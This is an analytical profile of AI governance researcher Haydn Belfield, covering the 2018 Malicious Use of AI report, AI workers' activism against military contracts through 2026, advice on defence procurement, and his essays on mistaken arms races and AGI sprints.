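# Haydn Belfield on AI races, expert activism and compute governance

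## From Parliament to existential risk research

Haydn Belfield works on the politics and security of artificial intelligence. Early in his career, he worked at a start-up charity in Oxford and in the offices of Labour MPs in the British Parliament. In January 2017 he joined the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Throughout his public work, Belfield argues that the people who build AI can limit what armies do with it, that governments can race to develop a technology when no rival is competing, and that the specialised chips AI depends on give states a practical way to control it.

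Belfield says he became interested in existential risk before he worked in politics. In an interview that CSER published during the Covid-19 pandemic, he dates the interest to Christmas 2003, when his parents gave him *Our Final Century*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees on whether humanity would survive the next hundred years. It fascinated him, though he never imagined he could contribute to the field. He went on to study Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oriel College, Oxford, and spent part of one summer reading *Global Catastrophic Risks* and papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

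Belfield started his first job, at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), on the last day of his last term. CEA promotes the use of reason and evidence to work out how to help others as much as possible. It was then a start-up in a basement under an estate agent's, and held team meetings in the yard. Belfield was its first Development Director, a title charities usually give their head of fundraising. He also contributed to a report there, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*.

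He then went to Parliament to work for several Labour MPs, including as Senior Parliamentary Researcher to a member of the Shadow Cabinet, the group of opposition MPs who each shadow a government minister. He also campaigned in the referendums on Scottish independence and EU membership, the 2015 general election and two leadership contests. He told CSER that every one of these campaigns went "pretty disastrously" for the party. Scottish voters did, however, reject independence, as Labour had asked. He says he influenced party policy and contributed to the manifesto.

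In 2016 he worked part-time at Oxford again, as a Policy Associate at the Global Priorities Project. There he co-wrote *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a report on emerging technologies and security that the Finnish government had commissioned. Later that year CSER advertised for an Academic Project Manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research. Belfield got the job, having gained roughly one of these kinds of experience in each of his previous jobs.

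Belfield was interested in existential risk before he worked for Labour in Parliament. The CEA post and the report on technological risks both came first, which supports the account on his employer's website, even though people tend to make their careers look more consistent in such accounts. There is no sign that he planned this path, though. By his own account, he first thought he might be useful to the field when he saw the advertisement, thirteen years after the book.

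CSER, which Rees helped to found, studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also at Cambridge, studies what AI will mean for society, both now and in the coming decades. Belfield's full title at CSER was Research Associate and Academic Project Manager, and he was also an Associate Fellow of CFI. According to CSER, the centre tripled in size in his first five years, while he advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, the EU, the UN, the OECD and leading technology companies. By the following year, his University of Cambridge page listed him as a Research Fellow of CFI and co-chair of its Global Politics of AI Project. He has written on climate change, pandemics and societal collapse, but mostly on AI and security.

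Belfield's case for the field is that small risks add up. He told CSER that the chance of any one of these catastrophes in a given year is low, but the overall risk is high. For illustration, a constant one-in-500 chance each year would come to about 18% over a century, since the chance of escaping every year is 0.998 to the power of 100. The result depends on the one-in-500 figure, and there is no series of past extinctions from which to estimate the real one. Belfield is nonetheless optimistic about the prospects. His remedies are research, policy development, advocacy and building the field, a list that gives political work at least as much weight as scholarship.

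### The Malicious Use report

In February 2018, thirteen months after Belfield arrived at CSER, 26 researchers from universities, companies and think tanks published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a long report on what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

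Belfield's official profiles list the report first among his key publications, but he is eighteenth in an author list ordered by contribution. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER led the drafting, after chairing the two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 from which the report grew. Belfield is not on the workshop's list of participants. The co-authors also acknowledge many disagreements among themselves. The report is therefore good evidence of the questions being discussed around Belfield in those first months, but weak evidence of his own opinions.

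Brundage and colleagues based their argument on the properties of AI. It is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve harmless or harmful ends. For example, software that finds flaws in code helps both attackers and defenders. A trained system is cheap to run and easy to copy, and it can distance attackers from their victims. New methods spread within days or weeks because researchers publish most of what they find. Brundage and colleagues expected familiar attacks to become more common, and new attacks to appear that no human could carry out unaided. They also expected the typical attack to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

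Their standard example is spear phishing, in which an attacker studies one person and then writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than mass spam but takes skilled labour, so attackers have to choose between quality and quantity. Once software can do the research and writing, they can send tailored messages in bulk.

Brundage and colleagues sort the threats into three domains and place spear phishing under digital security. In 2018 the evidence in that domain was still limited, and it came from researchers rather than attackers. A team at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got people to click on links that could have been malicious. Others had trained a program to alter malware until antivirus tools missed it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack.

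Physical security covers attacks with drones, robots and subverted vehicles. In one hypothetical scenario, a cleaning robot slips in among a German ministry's own machines, sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. The authors found a point of control here that software lacks, because a fairly small number of manufacturers made the hardware. One of them, DJI, held about 70% of the consumer drone market, so a regulator at least knew which companies to approach. They added that the market might become less concentrated over time.

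The third domain, political security, covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Brundage and colleagues worried most about authoritarian states, which could already gather data on most citizens. Many of these states could not afford to use the data efficiently, but AI would lower the cost. The report had several ideas for protecting public debate in democracies, but Brundage and colleagues thought it would be harder to keep authoritarian governments from making full use of AI.

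The report makes four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow from disciplines with longer experience of misuse, above all computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find the weak points.
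4. The discussion should take in more people, from national security experts to the general public.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately kept these recommendations modest, preferring to identify areas for research rather than make detailed proposals that might not work. The recommendations rely heavily on the conscience of AI researchers, and the measures to explore include ethics teaching, professional standards and protection for whistleblowers. Conscience has limits as a security policy, and Brundage and colleagues concede that attempts to restrict the spread of code are unlikely to work completely, since some people will not comply and well-funded attackers can steal it. In a 2020 paper on activism, Belfield took up the separate question of whether researchers can restrain their own employers and governments.

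The report says very little about races between states. It excludes any "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, as well as conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. It calls these threats "real, important, and urgent" but leaves them for others, because its subject is malicious use, which requires somebody who intends harm, whereas a race can ruin every competitor even if each only means to keep up. States appear elsewhere in the report as attackers, censors, and rivals whose competition may hold back the sharing of defences. The report also briefly discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one. Belfield and his co-authors judged a strong international ban unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it, and doubted that arms control would stop terrorists in any case. Belfield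 later addressed the excluded problem of races in his 2022 essays on mistaken races.

An appendix of longer-term open questions includes compute among its topics. Compute is the computing power, from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days.

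Brundage and colleagues asked whether anyone could monitor the world's computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile material and chemical plants. They thought such monitoring would be valuable if governments ever wanted enforceable limits on how people use the hardware. They also asked whether it might encourage wasteful "racing" to own the most computing power. Belfield later wrote about both compute governance and AI races.

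The same appendix expresses doubts about export controls. Governments had run into difficulties when they tried to control encryption software that way, and AI, like encryption, consisted of algorithms that run on general-purpose machines. This is a good objection to controls on code, but it is much weaker against controls on chips, and the authors had noticed that AI was moving onto specialised hardware. Belfield's compute papers start from these two points.

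Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, fell outside the paper's five-year window. The paper mentions a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that machines would outperform people at every task the survey listed within fifty years, before returning to threats such as phishing and drones.

Belfield's later work is more often about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of a given time. The frontier moves whenever someone releases a better model, which makes it difficult to write rules for. One solution is to define the category by what the systems can do. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo that Belfield co-wrote under a Cambridge affiliation, defines "advanced AI" as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful ones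 today. Belfield's own work mainly uses training compute instead, a cruder measure that a regulator can calculate before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

### Arms control as a doctoral subject

While working at Cambridge, Belfield has also been a doctoral candidate in International Relations at Brasenose College, Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* page, the thesis, *Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots*, is about why some arms control regimes do better than others. A regime is the set of treaties, inspections and habits by which states limit a kind of weapon. The title refers to nuclear weapons, biological weapons, cyber weapons and AI, and Belfield hopes to apply lessons from the first three to the international governance of AI.

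The comparison is promising because the three older cases turned out differently. Nuclear inspectors can account for fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 but never set up an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme despite the ban. No comparable treaty covers cyber weapons, and Brundage and colleagues had already noted that a UN expert group failed to make progress even on norms for hacking.

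The explanation for that record matters for whether AI can be controlled. If regimes hold when inspectors have something to inspect, controlling AI code looks close to hopeless because anyone can copy it, but controlling the hardware looks much more promising because it comes out of a few factories and fills large buildings. If regimes instead hold when the great powers happen to want them, being able to count chips will help little unless Washington and Beijing want a deal. It will be hard to separate these explanations using only three cases, because nuclear, biological and cyber weapons also differ in cost, secrecy and military usefulness.

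In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Access to advanced chips would be a key reason for states to join.

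## Whether AI workers can limit military uses of AI

Two years after the malicious use report, Belfield (2020) concluded in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had power as well as ethical concerns, and that companies and governments would have to negotiate with them. He was less certain that this would last.

Belfield defines activism broadly, to include strikes and boycotts but also framing an issue, setting standards, talking privately to decision-makers, campaigning in the media, founding research centres and sending evidence to government inquiries. His "AI community" is also broad, ranging from researchers and graduate students to campaigners and some technology workers more generally. These definitions make successes easy to find, since a new ethics centre counts as one even if it doesn't change what anyone builds. Cases in which activists wanted an organisation to give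 something up are more informative.

### The record from 2013 to 2019

Belfield starts with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013, and by the end of that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, had agreed to discuss such weapons. AI researchers briefed diplomats, helped make a viral video and organised open letters, one of which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time Belfield wrote. They did not get a ban, but Belfield thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at the same stage, both of which ended in treaties.

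In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they feared that one of its centres was developing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The boycotters got this assurance quickly and with little effort, but a university that had never planned to build LAWS could have given the same assurance.

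The case at Google is stronger because the company gave up business. In March 2018 staff learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Belfield says 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, while The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the number at about 4,000 and reports at least 12 resignations. In June Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

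The other protests of 2018 had mixed results. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters opposing work for US immigration agencies, but did not clearly succeed. Google employees also had to organise against a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

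### Experts and employees

The first of Belfield's two explanations for these results is that AI researchers form an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about their field. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Belfield takes five conditions for such a group's influence from the political scientist Mai'a Cross: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, the field has respected data and fits existing norms, the experts act early or on technical stages of policy, and they are more credible and united than their rivals.

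Belfield thought all five broadly favoured the AI community, with some weak points. Nobody could produce figures on the humanitarian harm of LAWS before armies used them. The debate would also become more political as its terms settled, and a rival network in favour of working with armies might be more united. He expected the community's opportunity for influence to shrink but not disappear.

His other explanation is that AI researchers are employees who are hard to replace. Bargaining power, in the definition he uses, is the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own. He assesses five factors:

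1. Online services need constant upkeep, so managers cannot easily sit out a dispute. Google also depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, while Palantir, a data company, relies on a few large clients. This favours staff.
2. The structure of bargaining favours employers. Few technology workers belong to a union, and non-disclosure agreements keep many from speaking even after they leave.
3. AI companies need highly skilled people and cannot run on a skeleton crew, which favours staff.
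4. Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply. People with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.
5. Workers seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.

Only the structure of bargaining counted against AI workers. Belfield was cautious about the labour market, though. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people, too wide a range to base a forecast on. He expected more graduates, but thought demand might grow just as fast.

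### Employees as a veto player

An appendix applies a political science model of veto players, actors who must all agree before the status quo can change. Belfield's three players are the employees of American AI organisations, their managers and the US government. In 2020, the status quo was that few leading organisations did research on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for the government. The government and some managers wanted such work to become common. Many employees refused, and because all three players had to agree, the status quo held. Belfield suspects that managers and officials had thought only two players were involved.

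According to Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed the model, change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their aims are further apart, and when each player is more united. There are only three veto players here, so Belfield bases his case on how much the staff's aims differ from those of the other two, and on how united the staff are. He noted that the ethics principles the Pentagon was then considering might bring those aims closer together.

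The model assumes that managers need their employees' agreement, which is the claim it most needs to support. No company rule gave staff a vote on contracts, so they had a veto only if enough of them would leave and the company could not replace them. The model therefore depends on the same labour market as the bargaining argument. Even if staff have a veto at one company, the government can hire another. The Next Web notes that Palantir took over Maven after Google dropped it.

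Belfield's forecast therefore depends on talent staying scarce and the community staying cohesive. He calls both open questions. His method cannot show how much each matters, because he chose the cases as illustrations and did not compare them with a set of failed campaigns. If most of the factors were favourable and some protests succeeded, any one of the factors might have caused the success, or none of them. The paper also concentrates on laboratories in the United States and Europe, so it barely addresses whether Chinese engineers could refuse military work.

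### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Belfield opens the paper with a quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet". Google's promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance was the biggest concession of 2018, but the company dropped it in February 2025, less than seven years later, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Hassabis co-wrote the justification. Google's *Responsible AI* cites a global competition for AI leadership and the belief that democracies should lead it.

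In 2026, the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow "any lawful" use of their models on classified networks. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and telling defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting.

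More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai on 27 April to refuse all classified work. They argued that safeguards would be unenforceable on networks Google could not monitor, AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports. Google signed a deal for classified military work at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Under the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at CFI, judged the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes'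 *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

So Google's staff were not a veto player in 2026, possibly because talent had become less scarce. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the workforce, and that companies now think AI may replace engineers. A current DeepMind researcher agreed that automation had made resistance harder. Belfield had considered that more graduates and less demanding work might make talent less scarce, but not that AI workers might build systems that replace them. The two accounts are only impressions, though, and companies could lay off engineers in general while still facing a severe shortage of the few people who can train the best models.

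The stakes had changed much more visibly. Maven was worth a few million dollars, while The Next Web values the classified market at tens of billions. A company that refused also risked being treated as Anthropic had been. Even if staff could do a company as much harm as in 2018, that harm now had to outweigh far more potential revenue and a possible punishment. In Belfield's model, the government wants companies to cooperate but does not penalise them for refusing.

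General-purpose AI has also made it much harder for staff to refuse military work. An engineer can refuse to join a drone project. But when the Pentagon gets access to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, the work that improves Gemini for schools and offices also improves it for the armed forces. To withhold their labour from the military, staff would have to stop working on the company's main product. Google now takes into account the same distinction, between contracts that need bespoke research and those that can rely on "general purpose, widely-available technology".

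The evidence on cohesion is mixed. The letter eventually drew around a thousand signatures, far fewer than the Maven petition, although its signatories were unusually senior. In February about 800 Google and 100 OpenAI employees had signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic, which showed solidarity across companies. But many Google staff had not heard of the Pentagon deal. Belfield had listed mailing lists and internal chat rooms among the community's resources, but these belonged to the employer. The former employee said that after Maven, Google shut down many of the lists and its internal social network.

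In a survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. A campaign against killer robots can unite these researchers, but a contract for any lawful purpose is likely to divide them, because it covers meeting notes as well as targeting.

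The best evidence for Belfield's view comes from OpenAI. Its deal led to dissent among staff, a consumer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Chief executive Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. This fits Belfield's point that companies with millions of ordinary customers are easier to embarrass. The pressure led to better terms but did not end the contract.

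Some of those who lost the argument at Google left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, research scientist Alex Turner describes spending two months trying to stop the deal. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. Belfield had worried about non-disclosure agreements, and Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google, as 王 (2026) reports in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*. She still spoke publicly, and Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force a U-turn on gagging former staff.

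Others are trying to change the structure of bargaining, the one factor Belfield had marked as unfavourable. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind in the UK. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports 98% support among members of one of them, the Communication Workers Union, but staff as a whole had not voted (Fortune, 2026). Google declined and offered mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that can order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

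As of 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) expected about 1,200 employees to vote soon on union recognition (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Winning the vote would not automatically give them this right, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. They would still have to persuade Google to include weapons in the bargaining.

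### Advice to the Ministry of Defence

Belfield has also tried to influence the military as a buyer of AI. In 2020 he, Amritha Jayanti and Shahar Avin sent *Written Evidence* to the UK Parliament's Defence Committee, which was examining how the Ministry of Defence (MoD) buys equipment. This was activism by his own broad definition, but its tone was very different from that of an open letter. The three authors assumed that the MoD would buy many machine learning systems over the next five to ten years, and did not ask it to stop.

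They feared that the MoD would buy such systems too early, before they were reliable, safe and secure. CSER's summary of the evidence explains why this could easily happen. Private companies lead the field, a handful of multinationals dominate its research and infrastructure, and products change so quickly that most are new to the buyer. Developers seldom work to the level of safety that defence needs, and the MoD may lack staff who can recognise this. Official assurances about responsible autonomy focused on the soldier operating the system, but flaws can enter earlier, during design or procurement.

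They made four recommendations:

1. The MoD should get better at assessing systemic risk when it buys equipment.
2. It should set clear lines of responsibility, so that senior officials answer for errors in procurement and have a reason to prevent them.
3. It should keep its procurement standards flexible, because international standards for autonomous systems may shift.
4. It should update its definition of lethal autonomous weapons to match those of Britain's allies.

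The definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons any rule would cover. The MoD reserved the word for systems that could understand higher-level intent, so a weapon could choose and attack its own targets without counting as autonomous. The American definition requires only that a system can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Belfield and his co-authors argued that the British wording kept the UK from leading internationally and left its own buyers uncertain.

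Definitions were still in dispute five years later. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) complain that some proposed thresholds exclude most weapons now in use. They also describe AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions of military governance, a much bleaker picture than Belfield's in 2020. They have reason to stress this isolation, since they are arguing for researchers to have a larger role. They too think researchers should work directly with armed forces.

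Working with the buyer avoids one weakness of employee pressure. If Google's staff stop a contract, Palantir can take it, whereas a procurement standard applies to every supplier. But advisers have nothing to withhold. The MoD could ignore Belfield, Jayanti and Avin without consequence, while Google in 2018 could not be sure that ignoring its engineers would be as safe. In 2022 Belfield was still advising scientists not to surrender their power.

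## When a technology race is a mistake

In 2022, Belfield worried that scientists might use this power to start a race that no rival was running. His essay *Are you really in a race?* is about sprints, meaning crash national programmes. His benchmark for the scale of a sprint is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. He uses the term "mistaken race" for a sprint against a rival who is not sprinting.

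His argument has five steps:

1. Leading experts believed that a dangerous rival was sprinting towards a new weapon.
2. The rival had decided against it.
3. The experts' advocacy and labour made their own country's sprint possible.
4. The main effect was to bring the weapon into the world sooner, in a way that made the arms race more intense.
5. People who work on AI could make the same mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), most likely by backing an American project out of fear of a Chinese one.

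### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and many of the physicists who later joined the Manhattan Project were Jewish refugees who feared what Hitler would do with such a weapon. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. By Belfield's account, Hitler decided against a German programme in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist involved, also could not rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

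Other accounts support Belfield on the main point. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, which draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein, dates the German judgement to the end of 1942 and says that research continued but never grew into an industrial programme. Max Perutz concludes in *War on Heisenberg*, published in the London Review of Books, that the German physicists wanted a reactor and that Heisenberg apparently thought a bomb was not feasible.

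The claim about timing is much weaker. Belfield thinks it plausible that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the spending would have been hard to justify in peacetime and the Soviet Union caught up in four years only through espionage. He speculates that a bomb in the mid-1950s would have arrived after Stalin's death, when international control might have had a better chance. But the Manhattan Project took about four years, so a ten-year delay would require that no country started in earnest until about 1950, which is a strong assumption given the early Cold War.

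It is also unclear whether anyone could have discovered the mistake in time. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, points out that by summer 1942 the British knew German heavy water was going to only two addresses, at least one of them purely academic, and did not tell the Americans. This clue was useful but not conclusive, because a bomb made from enriched uranium needs no heavy water. Preston (2017), in a student thesis at Columbia, finds that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered.

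### The missile gap

The second case begins in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Sputnik followed in October, and in November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". With a few hundred missiles, the Soviets could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem during these years at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and Belfield relies heavily on Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, when the United States had about forty.

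Belfield dates this estimate to 7 June 1961, but in the declassified record the June estimate gave the Soviets 50 to 100 launchers. The revision came in September, and the State Department's Office of the Historian has published it as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. It gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, with a note that the true number might be only "a few". The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. On the agreed range, the American lead was between 1.6 and 4 to one. Ellsberg's ten to one may be closer to the truth, but it falls outside that range.

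But the gap was an illusion. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had forecast a year earlier that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force, which would operate America's ICBMs, forecast 200. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast 50, the closest to the actual number.

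Belfield also says that the Soviets decided against a build-up in 1958. In September 1961, American analysts instead thought that Soviet leaders had found their first missile too cumbersome, deployed only a few, and pressed on with a smaller one. The analysts believed these leaders still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. By October 1963, 105 to 120 were operational, according to a later estimate from the Office of the Historian. So the Soviets had postponed their build-up, which is weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than Ellsberg took it to be.

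This makes it harder to accept Belfield's suggestion that the American sprint brought ICBMs forward by around five years. In his own timeline, the United States tried and failed to launch an ICBM in June 1957, eleven weeks before the first Soviet success. Fear of a missile gap therefore cannot explain why America developed the weapon, though it can explain the haste and the number of missiles built.

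### What Belfield wants experts to do

Belfield draws three lessons. The first is that nobody should back a sprint unless they are highly confident that a rival is already sprinting. He suggests looking for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government budgets and the location and use of computing power. Spies and open sources can help too.

Belfield also tells experts to be suspicious of demands for secrecy. His best example is Joseph Rotblat, who learned from a British colleague in autumn 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter. Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons, in case others followed. In the missile case, officials classified the corrected figures above Top Secret, so the myth persisted after the figures had been corrected.

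But secrecy does not always protect a myth. Secret intelligence ended the missile gap myth, and much of it is still redacted in the published estimate. An outsider in 1960 had no better information than Ellsberg did. Rotblat's case supports the narrower rule that scientists should worry when officials stop them from telling each other why they have changed their minds.

The third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. One reader found this puzzling, since the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, though for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts should not join a sprint merely because it seems inevitable and they hope to shape it from inside, and that they should be ready to leave once their reason for joining has gone. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other senior physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost the argument and,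 Belfield says, carried on working. He refers to his 2020 paper on activism, so this lesson depends on the same condition, that the scientists are hard to replace.

Much of the essay describes life at RAND, because Belfield expected readers worried about AI to recognise it. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in a building whose lights stayed on all night. The analysts were well paid, overwhelmingly male and very blunt with each other, and believed they understood the danger better than generals or presidents did. Ellsberg and another young colleague did not join the pension scheme, because they did not expect to live to collect it. Belfield had heard people in the AI risk community say the same about their own pensions.

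RAND's analysts were intelligent and sincere, and they debated fiercely, but they did not question the secret estimates they all started from. Their example shows that these qualities are not enough to prevent such a mistake. This community's resemblance to them does not show that it has made the same mistake, since people who are right about an emergency also work late.

### Objections and a softer version

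An early reader, apparently the security researcher Christian Ruhl, criticized the essay for relying on hindsight. The reader argued that the Soviets did seem likely to dominate in rockets after Sputnik, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the Manhattan Project. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written in the essay that the scientists were arguably right to begin work on the bomb, given what they knew.

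In July 2022 he and Ruhl published *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which changed an earlier "arguably" to "surely". They concede that not all sprints are mistaken, and that some mistaken ones do no great harm. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming, a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a state faces. This is a fairer test than Belfield's original one, because a government can apply it before it knows for certain what its rival is doing.

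The article is written for policymakers and leaves out AGI and the comparison with RAND. It adds AI expert Missy Cummings's point that a country can easily fake progress in AI and frighten others into chasing abilities nobody has. The *Bulletin* gave Belfield and Ruhl its Leonard M. Rieser Award that December. Its editor, John Mecklin, singled out their concession about sprints when he explained the choice (Belfield and Ruhl 2022, *The Bulletin names Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl*).

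The article is less careful when it says that Einstein and Szilard called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. Einstein did say something close to this. The chemist Linus Pauling noted in 1954 that Einstein called signing the letter his one great mistake, but saw some justification in the danger of a German bomb. However, Einstein never worked on the Manhattan Project. Neither piece offers such a statement from Szilard. The essay quotes his remark that the first chain reaction would go down as "a black day", but he made it in December 1942, while he was still helping to build the bomb. Ellsberg's regret is much better documented. He called his part in the missile gap inexcusable.

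Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show how often races are mistaken. Belfield accepted this. He said he had wanted to give machine learning researchers a memorable cautionary tale, so that one day somebody would stop and check. He had listed other mistaken races, including a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when the United States built up a fleet of over 2,500 bombers while the Soviets had about 30 of the long-range bombers it feared. He had also listed an error in the other direction, in which the Soviets built an atomic bomb in four years after American experts had expected them to need ten.

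Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, give such underestimates much more weight. When the United States stopped increasing its number of missiles, partly to encourage Soviet restraint, the Soviets kept building and overtook it. All three work at think tanks and want a stronger American arsenal, but they cite two large classified studies from the Cold War, which found that each side responded to the other slowly and selectively. If the studies are right, restraint achieves less than arms controllers hope, and a mistaken sprint provokes the rival less than Belfield fears.

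In a third exchange, which improved the argument, a reader pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the information Rotblat acted on, and almost all of them stayed. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, and noted that the United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either. A large programme gives people careers and budgets to defend. This version of the argument avoids the charge of hindsight, because it is about why the work continued after the reason for it had gone and does not require anyone in 1939 to have known better.

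### Is China sprinting towards AGI?

In 2022 Belfield put the cost of an AGI sprint at about $84 billion a year, or 0.4% of US GDP. The same share would now be over $120 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is more than 2.5% of GDP and not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. The total for the first four companies is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

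Most of this money pays for data centres and chips that also serve ordinary customers, and it comes from rival companies, whereas Belfield's examples were state programmes. But even if only a sixth of the money went into developing frontier models, that amount would pass his threshold.

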